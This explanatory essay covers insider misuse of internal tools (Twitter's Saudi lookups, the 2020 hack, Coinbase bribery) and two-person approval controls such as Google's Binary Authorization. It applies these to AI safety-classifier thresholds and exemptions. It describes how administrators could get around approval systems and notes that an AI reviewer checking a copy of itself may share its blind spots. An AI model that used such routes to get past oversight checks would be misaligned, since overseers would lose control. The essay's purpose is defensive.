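At Twitter (now X), one employee with the right internal tool could read a user's private details or shut an account without asking anyone, whereas Meta's rules passed through several people before they took effect. Such a tool typically lets a support agent type in a username and see the email address, phone number and recent IP addresses, which identify an internet connection and often its rough location. It may also let the agent suspend the account or reset access to it. Support staff need these functions because users lose their passwords and report impostors every day. Employees misused Twitter's tools in 2014 and 2015, a departing worker did so in 2017, and outside attackers did so in 2020.

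### Lookups for Saudi Arabia

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In December 2014 he met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman, in London and accepted a luxury watch. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), he then repeatedly used a tool called Profile Viewer to open the record of @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Binasaker paid him $300,000 in three transfers, two of them after Abouammo had left Twitter.

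Ali Alzabarah was a Twitter engineer who helped keep the site running, a job that didn't involve individual accounts. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Letitia Wu (2019) alleged that he viewed the data of more than 6,000 users between May and November 2015. He viewed about 5,500 of them on 14 June, or roughly eight a minute for nearly 12 hours, possibly through bulk searches. He kept looking people up while on leave in Saudi Arabia that summer. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that his access to Profile Viewer may have been "grandfathered", meaning that he had kept an old permission.

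Saudi Arabia could also get users' data legally. US law lets a company hand data to a government in an emergency that threatens someone's life, and Twitter granted several such Saudi requests. Alzabarah could see more than those requests produced, including a log of everything a user did on the site. On 6 June 2015 he opened four accounts in half an hour. About five hours later, a Saudi official saved a note about the same four people. The note gave one user's likely name and age and the time of a login that day. Twitter had no record of an emergency request for two of the four.

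At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi Arabia had detained and tortured her brother, a Red Cross worker, over a satirical Twitter account. Her testimony illustrates the harm an anonymous critic can face if identified, though it doesn't by itself show that a Twitter employee identified him.

Twitter had records of these lookups, but apparently nobody acted on them for months. The appeal court's opinion cites a New York Times report that Twitter received a warning about Saudi operatives and an employee in late 2015. The company confronted Alzabarah on 2 December, more than five months after the day of 5,500 lookups. He said he had looked up the accounts out of curiosity. Twitter took his laptop and put him on leave. The next morning he flew to Saudi Arabia with his family and resigned by email on the way.

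In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years. The appeal court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentence, and he left prison in June 2025.

On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one of Abouammo's six convictions, for sending the FBI a fake invoice, because prosecutors had tried him in California although he made the invoice at home in Seattle, according to the Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) left the other five convictions in place and returned the case to the appeal court. When prosecutors announced the charges in 2019, they believed that Alzabarah was in Saudi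 Arabia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, so the charges against him remain allegations.

### Eleven minutes on a last day

On 2 November 2017, President Trump's account disappeared for about 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error, then said a customer support employee had deactivated it on their last day. The worker, a contractor, later told TechCrunch that a user had reported the account near the end of his final shift. He said he started the deactivation and left the building, not expecting it to go through.

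In November 2017, a Twitter support worker deactivated President Trump's account. Deactivating accounts was part of his job, so he didn't need to steal a password or get around a rule. The tool let him deactivate the president's account the same way he would a spammer's. Twitter said it had added safeguards but didn't describe them.

### Attackers with employees' logins

On 15 July 2020, outsiders used the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Apple and others to ask followers for Bitcoin, promising to return double. They had phoned Twitter employees, claiming to be from the IT department, and deceived four of them, according to Hinshaw's *NYS DFS Publishes its Investigative Report of the Twitter Hack* (2020), a law firm's summary of an investigation by the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS).

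Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that some of the employees the attackers first targeted couldn't open the account tools. The attackers used those employees' logins to learn how the company worked, then targeted colleagues who had access to the tools. They also got past Twitter's two-factor login checks. They targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the full data of seven.

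The attackers collected over $118,000 in an hour, according to The Regulatory Review's *Social Media's Cybersecurity Shortcomings*. That is a small sum given that they could post as a former president and a presidential candidate. The main attacker was 17. Someone who wanted to crash a share price or start a panic could have done far more damage with the same access.

Twitter wrote that access to these tools was "strictly limited" and granted only for valid business reasons. That month, two former employees told Reuters that more than 1,000 employees and contractors had had access earlier in the year. Both statements could be true, because a company with support teams around the world may have a thousand people with a valid reason to use them.

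DFS got involved because the attackers had also taken over the accounts of cryptocurrency firms. Its report found inadequate access controls, identity management and monitoring, according to Cooley's *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report*. Epstein Becker Green's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack* notes that Twitter had also been without a chief information security officer since December 2019. DFS wanted a dedicated regulator for the largest social media companies.

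After the attack, Twitter restricted access to its internal tools and warned that it would respond more slowly to support requests and reports of abusive tweets. Such restrictions usually slow down a platform's support staff and moderators.

### What each control would have stopped

Six controls bear on these cases. The table gives rough judgements, since Twitter never published in detail how its tools worked.

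| Control | Saudi lookups, 2014–15 | Trump's account, 2017 | Takeovers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes | No | Partly |
| Access tied to an open support case | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Second approver for high-profile accounts | Partly | Yes | Probably |
| Immediate removal of leavers' access | No | Only if done before the last shift | No |
| Alerts on unusual lookups | Alzabarah, but probably not Abouammo | No | Would have cut it short |
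| Logs that tool users can't edit | No, but they provide evidence | No | No |

Least privilege would have ended the Saudi lookups, because neither man needed users' private data for his job. Permissions like Alzabarah's last until someone removes them, so it helps if each one expires after a few months unless a manager renews it. Wu wrote that since December 2015 Twitter had restricted user data to people whose duties required it. This fixed the 2015 problem but didn't stop the 2020 attackers, who targeted the people who still had access. Giving fewer people access would still have helped, because it is easier to train 100 people than 1,000 and to give each one a physical security key, which won't work on a fake login page.

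When a company ties access to open support cases, an agent can see a user's record only while handling a case about that user. Alzabarah could hardly have had thousands of such cases. But anyone can open a case by complaining, which weakens the control. In early 2015 the Saudi official complained to Twitter's support team about an account impersonating a member of the royal family, and Abouammo opened that account's record the same week. Someone had also reported Trump, according to the contractor. The control is stronger if the system assigns cases at random, so that agents can't choose them, and shows only the details each case requires. For example, an agent can judge whether an account is an impostor without seeing its owner's phone number.

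A second approver would have been the best protection for Trump's account, because someone else would have had to confirm the 2017 deactivation, and a colleague is unlikely to approve that by accident. According to press reports in July 2020, Twitter had given his account extra protection after 2017, which may be why the attackers didn't take it over. If changes to Obama's account had required a second approver, the attackers would have had to deceive that employee too. This was possible, since they had already deceived four people, but the approver would have had an obvious reason to refuse a request to hand over a former president's account.

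Twitter couldn't have required two people to approve every routine request, so it would have needed a list of protected accounts. Fame is a poor way to choose those accounts. Most of the users Alzabarah looked up were presumably not famous, and a lookup may endanger an anonymous critic with 200 followers more than a film star. Companies should protect not only celebrities but also dissidents and journalists, whose accounts they often can't identify.

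The basic rule of removing access as soon as someone leaves would not have stopped any of the episodes. The contractor still worked for Twitter when he acted. To prevent such an act, a company would have to remove the power to deactivate accounts when someone gives notice, or at least before their last shift. It should also suspend access during long leave, which would have stopped Alzabarah's lookups from Saudi Arabia that summer. After Abouammo left, he repeatedly asked former colleagues at Twitter to verify accounts for Saudi officials, which closing his own account couldn't prevent. Staff should treat a former colleague's request like anyone else's.

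Alerts based on daily volume are good at finding employees who do too many lookups. At eight lookups a minute, Alzabarah would have triggered an alert set at 200 a day in 25 minutes. Abouammo opened one critic's record on only seven days over more than ten weeks, so no sensible daily limit would have caught him. A better alert would have flagged any lookup by a media manager that wasn't tied to a case. Somebody also has to respond to alerts quickly, because Twitter couldn't take back data that had gone to a foreign government.

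Logs didn't prevent any of these lookups, but they were important to the prosecution. Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between Abouammo and Binasaker, and the trial judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed the data on. The circumstantial evidence included Twitter's records of when he opened each account. Tool users must therefore not be able to edit the log. Engineers who keep systems running can sometimes reach the machines that store logs, so a company should send copies to a separate system that those engineers can't change.

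### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

Criminals can also bribe support staff. In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had paid support agents outside the United States to copy customer data. The agents took the names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents of about 69,000 people, but no passwords or private keys. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them money. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest, and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million.

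Coinbase's monitoring had caught some agents looking at data without a business need in earlier months, and the company had fired them. It later concluded that the cases were part of one campaign. An alert about one agent should therefore prompt a check on whether other agents have looked up similar customers.

Reuters reported in June 2025 that one suspect, who worked for the outsourcing firm TaskUs in India, was caught photographing her screen with her own phone. Software logs can't record such a photograph, though they can record which customer was on the screen. Support agents open customer records all day, so case rules and limits only slow a bribed agent down. Showing agents less information is more useful, since few of them need to see an identity document and a system can usually confirm a customer's identity without displaying it.

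### The same console at an AI developer

AI developers need similar tools for their support and safety staff. Depending on their design, these tools may let an employee read a flagged conversation, lift a ban, raise a usage limit or exempt an account from a classifier.

The lesson about lookups applies almost unchanged to AI chatbots. Users tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, so a conversation can reveal much more than an email address. A government trying to identify its critics would have good reason to recruit someone who can read these conversations.

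Misuse of safety filter exemptions is harder to notice than the takeover of Obama's Twitter account, where his followers could see within minutes that something was wrong. The account holder gains from the misuse and has no reason to complain, and the public cannot see that an account has lost its filter. The developer therefore has to look for misuse itself. A program could compare the list of exempt accounts with the list of approved cases every night and report any exemption without an approved case. This check would take little work and would also catch honest mistakes, such as an exemption that someone forgot to end.

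An AI developer might manage its classifier thresholds through configuration-as-code and still let a support agent turn the classifier off for one customer by ticking a box in an account tool. Ticking the box changes a row in a customer database, so people who review changes to the main configuration won't see it.

Safety exemptions are also easier to protect than Twitter's accounts, because they are much rarer than routine support requests and can last for months. A vaccine researcher can usually wait a day for one, so a developer can require two people every time. This works best if the person who vets the request and the person who grants the exemption are on different teams, and the console prevents either from doing both. Outsourced support agents shouldn't be able to grant exemptions.

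Two-person review is harder to apply to bans because automated systems ban innocent people, who deserve a quick answer. One agent could reasonably lift a ban for spam, while lifting a ban for questions about weapons should require a second person from the safety team. People would often pay a smaller bribe to have a ban lifted than to get an exemption, since a banned user may be able to open a new account. Someone who wants a model with its weapons filter switched off has few other ways to get it from that developer, and might pay an employee well for it.

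## How Google enforces a second approver in production, and its emergency path

Google has tried to stop people from changing the programs in its data centres alone, by having software refuse any change that only one person has handled. Google (2019) announced the main check, Binary Authorization for Borg, which covers configuration as well as code. Borg is the system that starts programs on Google's machines. It runs hundreds of thousands of jobs (a job is a running program with its settings), so one check there covers many services.

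### From an edit to a running job

According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, a change normally goes through these steps:

1. An engineer proposes the change in a central repository, and at least one other engineer approves it. The owners of the affected system have to approve changes to it.
2. The engineer merges the change into the repository.
3. A build service turns the merged code into a program. It runs in an isolated environment, away from the employees who start the builds.
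4. The build service signs a statement of the program's provenance. This lists the source code, the other components, the build settings and a cryptographic hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
5. The engineer asks Borg to run the program. Borg's central controller compares the request with the policy for that service. If the request passes, the controller issues the credentials the program needs to reach other services and their data. If it fails, Borg doesn't start the program.

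Borg makes this comparison even when the engineer has full authority to run the service. Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues explain in *Deploying Code*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, that an authorised person can still make a mistake or mean harm, so the system has to check what they are deploying.

The check on the signed statement has three parts. The checker verifies the signature, which rules out a forgery. It compares the hash in the statement with the program's hash, so nobody can attach a genuine statement to a different program. Then it tests the statement's contents against the policy, which might require that the code came from the right repository and that a colleague reviewed it.

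Google applies the same rule to any configuration that an engineer supplies when starting a job, so no one can start an approved program with an unreviewed flag value. Most organisations are much laxer. Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who would never build a live program from a private copy of the code "might not think twice" about deploying a setting that nobody has reviewed.

Google's build system used to store signed statements in a database and look them up by hash. Many builds produced an empty file, and all empty files have the same hash, so the database collected millions of statements under that one hash. Small settings files could have the same problem. If the files for a rude-language filter and a suicide filter both contained only "0.8", a statement issued for the first would also match the second. Each file should therefore name its classifier. Spradlin and colleagues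 recommend sending the statement along with the file, so that nobody has to search for it.

Google lets services that can't access sensitive data run under looser policies, some of which turn the check off. A job that only distributes classifier settings doesn't need to read user data, so a company that copied Google's rule literally might give that job the weakest protection. Google also exempts some machine-learning work from human review before deployment, because researchers change that code too often. It uses other controls for that work but doesn't describe them.

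### Commands that wait for a colleague

Binary Authorization controls which programs may run. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) point out in *Zero Touch Prod* that an engineer who operates a service could still shut it down or return it to an old version with a known flaw. An old settings file poses a similar risk, because a threshold that a colleague approved last year still has a valid signature. Spradlin and colleagues suggest a policy rule that rejects versions above a certain age.

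Zero Touch Prod is Google's project to stop people from changing production by hand. Every change must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand or go through an audited emergency path. Engineers do most administrative work by typing commands, so Google puts a proxy between them and the machines. The proxy is a program that receives a command, checks it and runs it for the engineer. The machines refuse direct connections except in emergencies. Google's published example is a command that stops a running job:

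1. The engineer types the command and adds the proxy's address.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group.
3. The policy marks the command as sensitive, so the proxy waits until someone in another group, the administrators' leads, approves it.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the result.

Google calls this multi-party authorization, and code review is one form of it. The proxy can also limit how fast a change spreads, and a separate safety check can block the shutdown of a service that people are still using.

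In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend narrow commands because the approver then knows exactly what they are authorising. Google's sample policy lets administrators run the tool with any parameters, so the approver has to read the whole command carefully. A command that sets one classifier's threshold to one number is about as narrow as possible. It also produces a useful log entry, whereas a record that an engineer opened a session on a server doesn't show what they did there.

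Czapiński and Wolafka use arithmetic to argue that large companies need this. They assume an on-call team of 14 engineers, each with a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is 1 − 0.999^14, or about 1.4%. With 100 teams and 1,400 engineers, it is 1 − 0.999^1,400, or about 75%. If an approver caught four mistakes in five, the chance would fall to about 24%. The four-in-five rate is invented, and an approver who handles dozens of requests a day could do much worse.

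Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of its outages. Its engineers set criteria for which outages counted, examined a sample of post-mortems (the reports that teams write after an outage) and extrapolated. It's unclear what the 13% is a share of, because the book refers to "all Google-evaluated outages" while Czapiński and Wolafka's slides refer to outages "in scope", which may be a smaller group. Google doesn't give the sample size, and the people who presented the figure were promoting the project. The estimate also covers all of Zero Touch Prod, so automation and speed limits may account for more of the benefit than the second approver does. Czapiński and Wolafka add that the savings were significantly higher than the investment, which is plausible for a company of Google's size.

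A second approver also has to be able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not want to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. These measures would help with an impatient senior engineer, but less with an owner like Musk, who also employs the security team.

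Another weakness is that the author and approver usually have the same kind of company computer, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the other. For very risky operations, Google can require the engineer to confirm the request on a separately secured phone. This confirmation alone doesn't stop a dishonest engineer, who will simply confirm, but combined with a colleague's approval it protects fairly well against both dishonest engineers and compromised computers.

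### A classifier threshold under the same rules

To protect its self-harm threshold this way, the hypothetical pharmacy would keep the number in a text file in a repository, with the classifier's name, its version and the range that earlier tests covered. Any engineer on the chatbot team could propose an edit, but only someone on the safety team could approve it. The repository would reject an approval from the edit's author.

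Before the approver looked at the edit, a program would run tests that the safety team owns. It would check that the value is between 0 and 1 and mark the edit "looser" or "stricter", since people easily confuse the two. It would then score a labelled sample of requests at both thresholds. For the change from 0.5 to 0.8, the approver would see both the 300 extra misses and the drop in wrong refusals.

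After approval, a deployment program would write the change to the store from which the chatbot reads its live settings. The program would run under its own machine identity, the only one with write access. Engineers' accounts could only read the store. Barrett and colleagues suggest having a separate system sign the file, so that an attacker who controlled the deployment program still couldn't introduce a new threshold.

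The deployment program would start with a few servers, and someone would sample what the new threshold let through. Approval can't replace these steps. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a caching change to YouTube that engineers were "pretty sure" was harmless. It crippled the site for 13 minutes, and a second engineer would probably have thought it was harmless too.

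Google's check on jobs covers the settings that come with a job when it starts. If a running job later fetches the number from a database, the number doesn't go through that check. The quota policy that brought down Google Cloud in June 2025 spread through a database, so the check presumably didn't apply to it. If the pharmacy kept the number in a database, it would need to protect the database itself.

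If an engineer tried to edit the live value directly, the store would normally block and log the attempt. But someone may still have an old permission, as Alzabarah did at Twitter, so a separate program should compare the live value with the last approved one. Google runs a similar check on its jobs at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if a job breaks the policy.

Checking once a day is too slow for a safety filter. If the pharmacy's 1,000 harmful requests arrive over a week, the looser threshold lets through about 43 extra ones a day. If the check ran every five minutes and restored the approved value, usually no extra harmful requests would get through. The check should also alert the safety team, because an unexplained edit may be the first sign of a stolen account.

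### Designing the emergency path

A program that restores the approved value will also undo an engineer's honest but hurried repair, so emergency edits need their own route. At Google, an engineer in an emergency can set a flag that makes Borg run code without the usual review or build, but must write a justification. The system logs this with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, if the approval service is down, an engineer calls the people who run it and can ask to act alone, giving a reason that should prompt security staff to look into it.

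The pharmacy should decide in advance what counts as an emergency. A good test is whether users are being harmed now and the normal route would take too long. Any on-call engineer could tighten a filter alone, as in OpenAI's emergency prompt edit, but loosening one alone should require the full emergency procedure.

Two time limits are useful here, one on the engineer's access (perhaps an hour) and one on the change itself. Google recommends temporary access, for example through group memberships that expire. But in describing Binary Authorization, it mentions only alerts and the daily check for emergency jobs, not automatic reversion.

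Automatic reversion is risky because it brings back the setting that caused the emergency. The system should warn people an hour before the emergency change expires, and a second person should be able to extend it.

The alert should go out when the engineer opens the emergency path, and the engineer must not be able to turn it off. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes such alerts, sent by email, text message or phone, for access to medical genetic reports.

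Google leaves most reviews of emergency access to the engineer's own team, for example at a weekly meeting. Barrett and colleagues argue that teammates know the work well enough to spot a colleague who keeps opening something they don't need. Google's central team looks for outside attackers, who may leave small traces across several teams. When a safety filter has been loosened, the reviewer should come from outside the team, because a team that gets complaints about false refusals has a reason to prefer looser filters. The reviewer should not have been involved in the incident and should start within a day. A teammate can supply the context.

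Barrett and colleagues also want teams to test the emergency path regularly, because a path that nobody has used for a year may well fail when someone needs it.

### When the exception became normal

Hospitals have long experience with break-glass access, because a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for permission to read the record. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose staff could open records outside their normal permissions by giving a reason. They found that staff did this too often and too widely for it to be an exception.

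*Experience-Based Access Management* (Gunter, Liebovitz and Malin, 2011) reports that staff used the exception more than 295,000 times in a single month. About 43% of the 12,258 users did so, and they opened the records of about 54% of the 99,352 patients this way. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each use, one month's log would take more than 9,800 hours, or the work of about 60 full-time people. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study comparing two ways of granting access, also found that a complete audit would not be feasible at a large hospital. Checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job.

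Many of the reasons staff entered were stock phrases or too vague to use, so Rostad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to search the log for misuse. A snooping employee could go unnoticed among hundreds of thousands of similar entries.

Most of these accesses were probably legitimate. The normal permissions apparently didn't fit how staff cared for patients, and *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems (2009)* concludes that access rules should follow care processes, which are often unpredictable. Rostad and Edsberg used the informative reasons in the log to start working out what normal access should have allowed. Companies can use their emergency logs the same way. If engineers keep using the emergency path for the same task, someone should build a safe command for it.

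Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, later found that staff at four health trusts could access more health data than their work required, and that the trusts didn't check this systematically. At two of the four, staff had borrowed each other's user IDs and passwords. Borrowed passwords would also defeat two-person review, because one person could write a change and approve it as a colleague.

Google ties sensitive access to a ticket or case number that a program can check, a control that would have stopped most of the Saudi lookups at Twitter. A menu of stock reasons wouldn't have solved the hospital's problem, since its staff already had one. For a safety setting, the ticket or case number should point to an open incident that names the affected classifier.

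### A blocked helpline at 3 AM

The pharmacy's chatbot gives at-risk customers a standard message with a crisis line number. One night the output classifier starts blocking that message.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:50 AM | An approved update to the output classifier goes live. The new version scores the crisis-line message at 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, so customers get an apology without the number. |
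| 3:00 AM | A monitoring program, which asks the chatbot a test question every five minutes, fails for the second time and pages the on-call engineer. |
| 3:05 AM | She finds the blocked messages in the log. She could restore the old classifier, but that would reopen a security hole that the update closed. |
| 3:07 AM | She opens the emergency path with the incident number and confirms on her phone. She gets write access to this classifier's settings for one hour, and the system alerts the safety and security teams. |
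| 3:10 AM | She adds an exemption for any reply that contains the crisis-line message. The system tries it on a few servers first, and it is live everywhere by 3:13. |
| 4:07 AM | Her write access ends. The exemption stays until 11 AM. |
| 10:30 AM | The safety team, using the normal route, exempts only replies that consist of the message and nothing else. A second person approves this. |
| 11:00 AM | The emergency exemption expires. |

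Raising the threshold to 0.65 would also have worked, but it would have loosened the filter for every reply about self-harm, and the exemption was narrower. Running the change on a small group of servers for a few minutes was also worthwhile, because one of Cloudflare's outages in 2025 began with an urgent protective change that went everywhere at once.

At 2 PM, a safety engineer who wasn't on call and hadn't worked on the classifier update begins the audit. He compares the log with the incident ticket and confirms that the on-call engineer changed only one setting during her hour of access. Then he reads all of the roughly 45 replies that the emergency exemption let through. Two gave a dangerous dose before the crisis-line message. The classifier would have been right to block them, but the exemption covered any reply that contained the message.

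Someone now has to decide whether the pharmacy can and should contact those two customers. The on-call engineer's decision was still sound, because at about six harmful requests an hour, waiting for the safety team's fix would have left roughly 46 people without the number. But a second person reading her edit at 3:10 might have asked whether "contains" should be "equals", and that change would have prevented both bad replies.

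The auditor should also review the approved update that caused the problem. Nobody had run the new classifier on the chatbot's own standard messages, so the safety team adds them to its tests. The team also writes a command that exempts one exact message, with the safe form built in, so the next engineer won't have to write a rule from scratch at night.

### The cost, and teams with nobody else awake

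Approval takes time from two people. If the pharmacy makes ten threshold changes a month and the approver spends half an hour on each, that adds up to five hours of the approver's time. This is reasonable for a safety filter, but applying the same rule to every command in the company would take a great deal of time. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise companies to classify access by risk rather than protect everything equally.

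The systems that enforce approvals take more work than the approvals themselves. Google lists the upkeep of its proxies among their drawbacks, along with errors in the access policy and resistance from engineers who would rather connect directly. A failed proxy can also stop everyone's work, so Google runs several copies. Spradlin and colleagues concede that signed provenance and the policies based on it may not make sense for a small organisation with little exposure to insider risk. They recommend securing one part of the process at a time. A small company could start by requiring an approval in its code repository, which GitHub and similar services offer as a setting.

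Finding a second approver at night is harder for small teams. Czapiński and Wolafka assume teams of 14 spread over two sites, with two engineers on call at a time, so someone is usually available to approve a change. A start-up with four engineers in one city can't staff nights that way. It can let the on-call engineer make a short list of pre-approved changes alone, such as tightening a filter or exempting one fixed message. Any other change at night needs the emergency path and a review the next morning.

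A founder who works alone has no second approver, but a waiting period can partly substitute for one. Any edit that loosens a safety filter could take effect only after 24 hours, with notice to an outside adviser who can object. The delay gives a tired founder time to notice a mistake, though it won't stop someone determined to make the change.

### Administrators of the enforcement system

An administrator who controls the approval system can get around it without breaking its rules. The simplest way is to create a second account, add it to the approvers' group and use it to approve their own change. They could also edit the policy so that changes to the threshold no longer need approval, or switch off the program that restores approved values.

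Google treats a change to a service's policy as a code change, so it needs a review. Google says the systems that enforce Binary Authorization are tightly controlled but gives no details. Spradlin and colleagues call locking out administrators the most challenging step in securing an automated system. They advise listing every path by which an administrator could make an unreviewed change, then finding a way to block each one. Google's proxies run each command under the engineer's own identity, so taking over a proxy doesn't by itself give an attacker high privileges.

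The pharmacy could require an existing safety approver to agree before anyone joins the approvers' group, and keep system administrators out of that group. It should also keep a tamper-evident log where the administrators can't reach it. Two dishonest employees could still cooperate, and Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that code review doesn't protect against collusion or against an attacker who has taken over several employees' accounts.

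Some account will always be able to override the rest. If the pharmacy rents its servers from a cloud company, this is usually the main account it opened with that company. That account can delete the repository, the logs and the approval system. The pharmacy can give the account's password to one person and its physical security key to someone in another department, so that both have to be present to log in.

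## What experiments show about checks by a second person

Google's software can prove that a second person approved a change, but not that this person looked at it properly. In experiments with nurses who checked each other's medicines and volunteers who could take bribes, a second person helped much less reliably than is usually assumed in rules on two-person review.

### When two people miss the same fault

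Suppose two people look at a change that contains a fault. The first misses it with probability p and the second with probability q. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it with probability pq. In practice people tend to miss the same things, and the correlation r measures how strongly. The chance that both miss the fault is then

pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The term after the plus sign is the covariance of the two errors, which is how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Some invented values show how much this term matters.

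| First person misses | Second person misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.5 | 20% |
| 31% | 31% | 0.5 | 20% |

A second person whose errors are unrelated to the first's cuts misses from 20% to 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two together miss 12%. A weaker reviewer with the same correlation adds nothing, because that reviewer misses every fault the first person missed. In the last row, both people have become less careful because each relies on the other, and together they do no better than one careful person.

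The approver at the hypothetical pharmacy reads the author's note that a new threshold "cuts false blocks by 90 per cent", so the approver starts from the author's number and will probably miss what the author missed. An AI model may have the same problem when it reviews a change written by another copy of the same model.

### Nurses who check each other's work

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing what the first one found. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the dose.

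Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The observers recorded how the nurses checked each of the 5,140 doses they gave to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared it with the patient's records to find errors.

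Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 92.5% of these, an incomplete check or none on 6.5%, and an independent check on only 36 doses, or 1%. Double-checking had no significant link with errors on these doses. The best estimate was an 11% reduction in the odds of an error, but the data were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase.

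For the other 1,577 doses a double check was optional, and nurses did one on 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower on those doses, and the potential severity was lower too. A nurse who asks for a check probably wants a real answer, which may be why it helped. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so the nurses who asked for them may also have been more careful.

The study included too few independent checks (36) to show whether independent checking works. It does show that staff can follow a rule almost perfectly without serving its purpose. The checks also took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

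*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observation and interview study of staff on children's wards, helps explain why nurses settle for primed checks. Nurses had to get two signatures with too few people and too little time, and a primed check let them do it. The researchers called the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably correct nearly every time, which makes the habit hard to break. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip the procedure, also lists interruptions, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse. An engineer with a dozen approvals waiting has similar reasons to skim.

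Checking is even harder in emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, double checks caught none of the 29 ordering and preparation errors that they could still have caught. In 14 cases, the two nurses went over the incorrect step together and didn't notice the error.

### A dispute over the same evidence

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched five databases and found 13 studies, three of which they rated as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that two checkers are better than one.

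The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, read the same studies more favourably. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, it counted seven studies that tested for a link between double-checking and errors, and wrote that all seven favoured it. It agreed that most of the studies were weak, and several relied on staff to report their own errors.

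Part of the disagreement concerns one simulation, in which nurses treated a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers had planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong vial. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, reports in *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* that 9% of nurses who checked alone found the wrong dose, against 33% of those who double-checked. For the wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. ISMP counts this as a success. Koyama and colleagues count it as finding no association, because it involved only 43 pairs of nurses and the difference in dosing errors could have been chance. The two groups also gave different drugs, and nurses may be warier of insulin, which the double-checking group gave. The result is encouraging, but it would need repeating with more nurses and the same drug in both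 groups.

*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (March 2026) reports a randomised simulation in which independent double-checking improved error detection among experienced nurses but not among nurses early in their careers. Double-checking took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. The researchers thought independent checks might be unsuitable as a universal rule, partly because of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when someone else shares the job. The choice of approver matters because if the pharmacy gives the job to its newest engineer when everyone else is busy, the check may delay the change without catching many more errors.

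Telling the checker what to look for can help a lot. In a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, included in ECRI's table, second nurses using a checklist detected 80% of wrong-patient errors when prompted to verify the patient's identity, compared with 15% without the prompt. An approval page could similarly ask "How many harmful requests in the sample would this threshold miss?" instead of "Approve?"

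### Two officials and one bribe

Companies also use a second approver to stop dishonest employees, on the theory that a briber would have to win over both people. Researchers who test this idea usually call it the four-eyes principle.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants in a game played for points worth five euro cents each. One round went as follows:

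1. A client offers an official a bribe of up to 12 points, and the experimenter triples it.
2. The official accepts or rejects it.
3. An official who accepts can do the client a favour, which gives the client 16 points, costs the official 4 and costs the public 24. The official can also keep the money and do nothing.

The public's losses fell on other participants or reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, so clients and officials could learn to trust each other.

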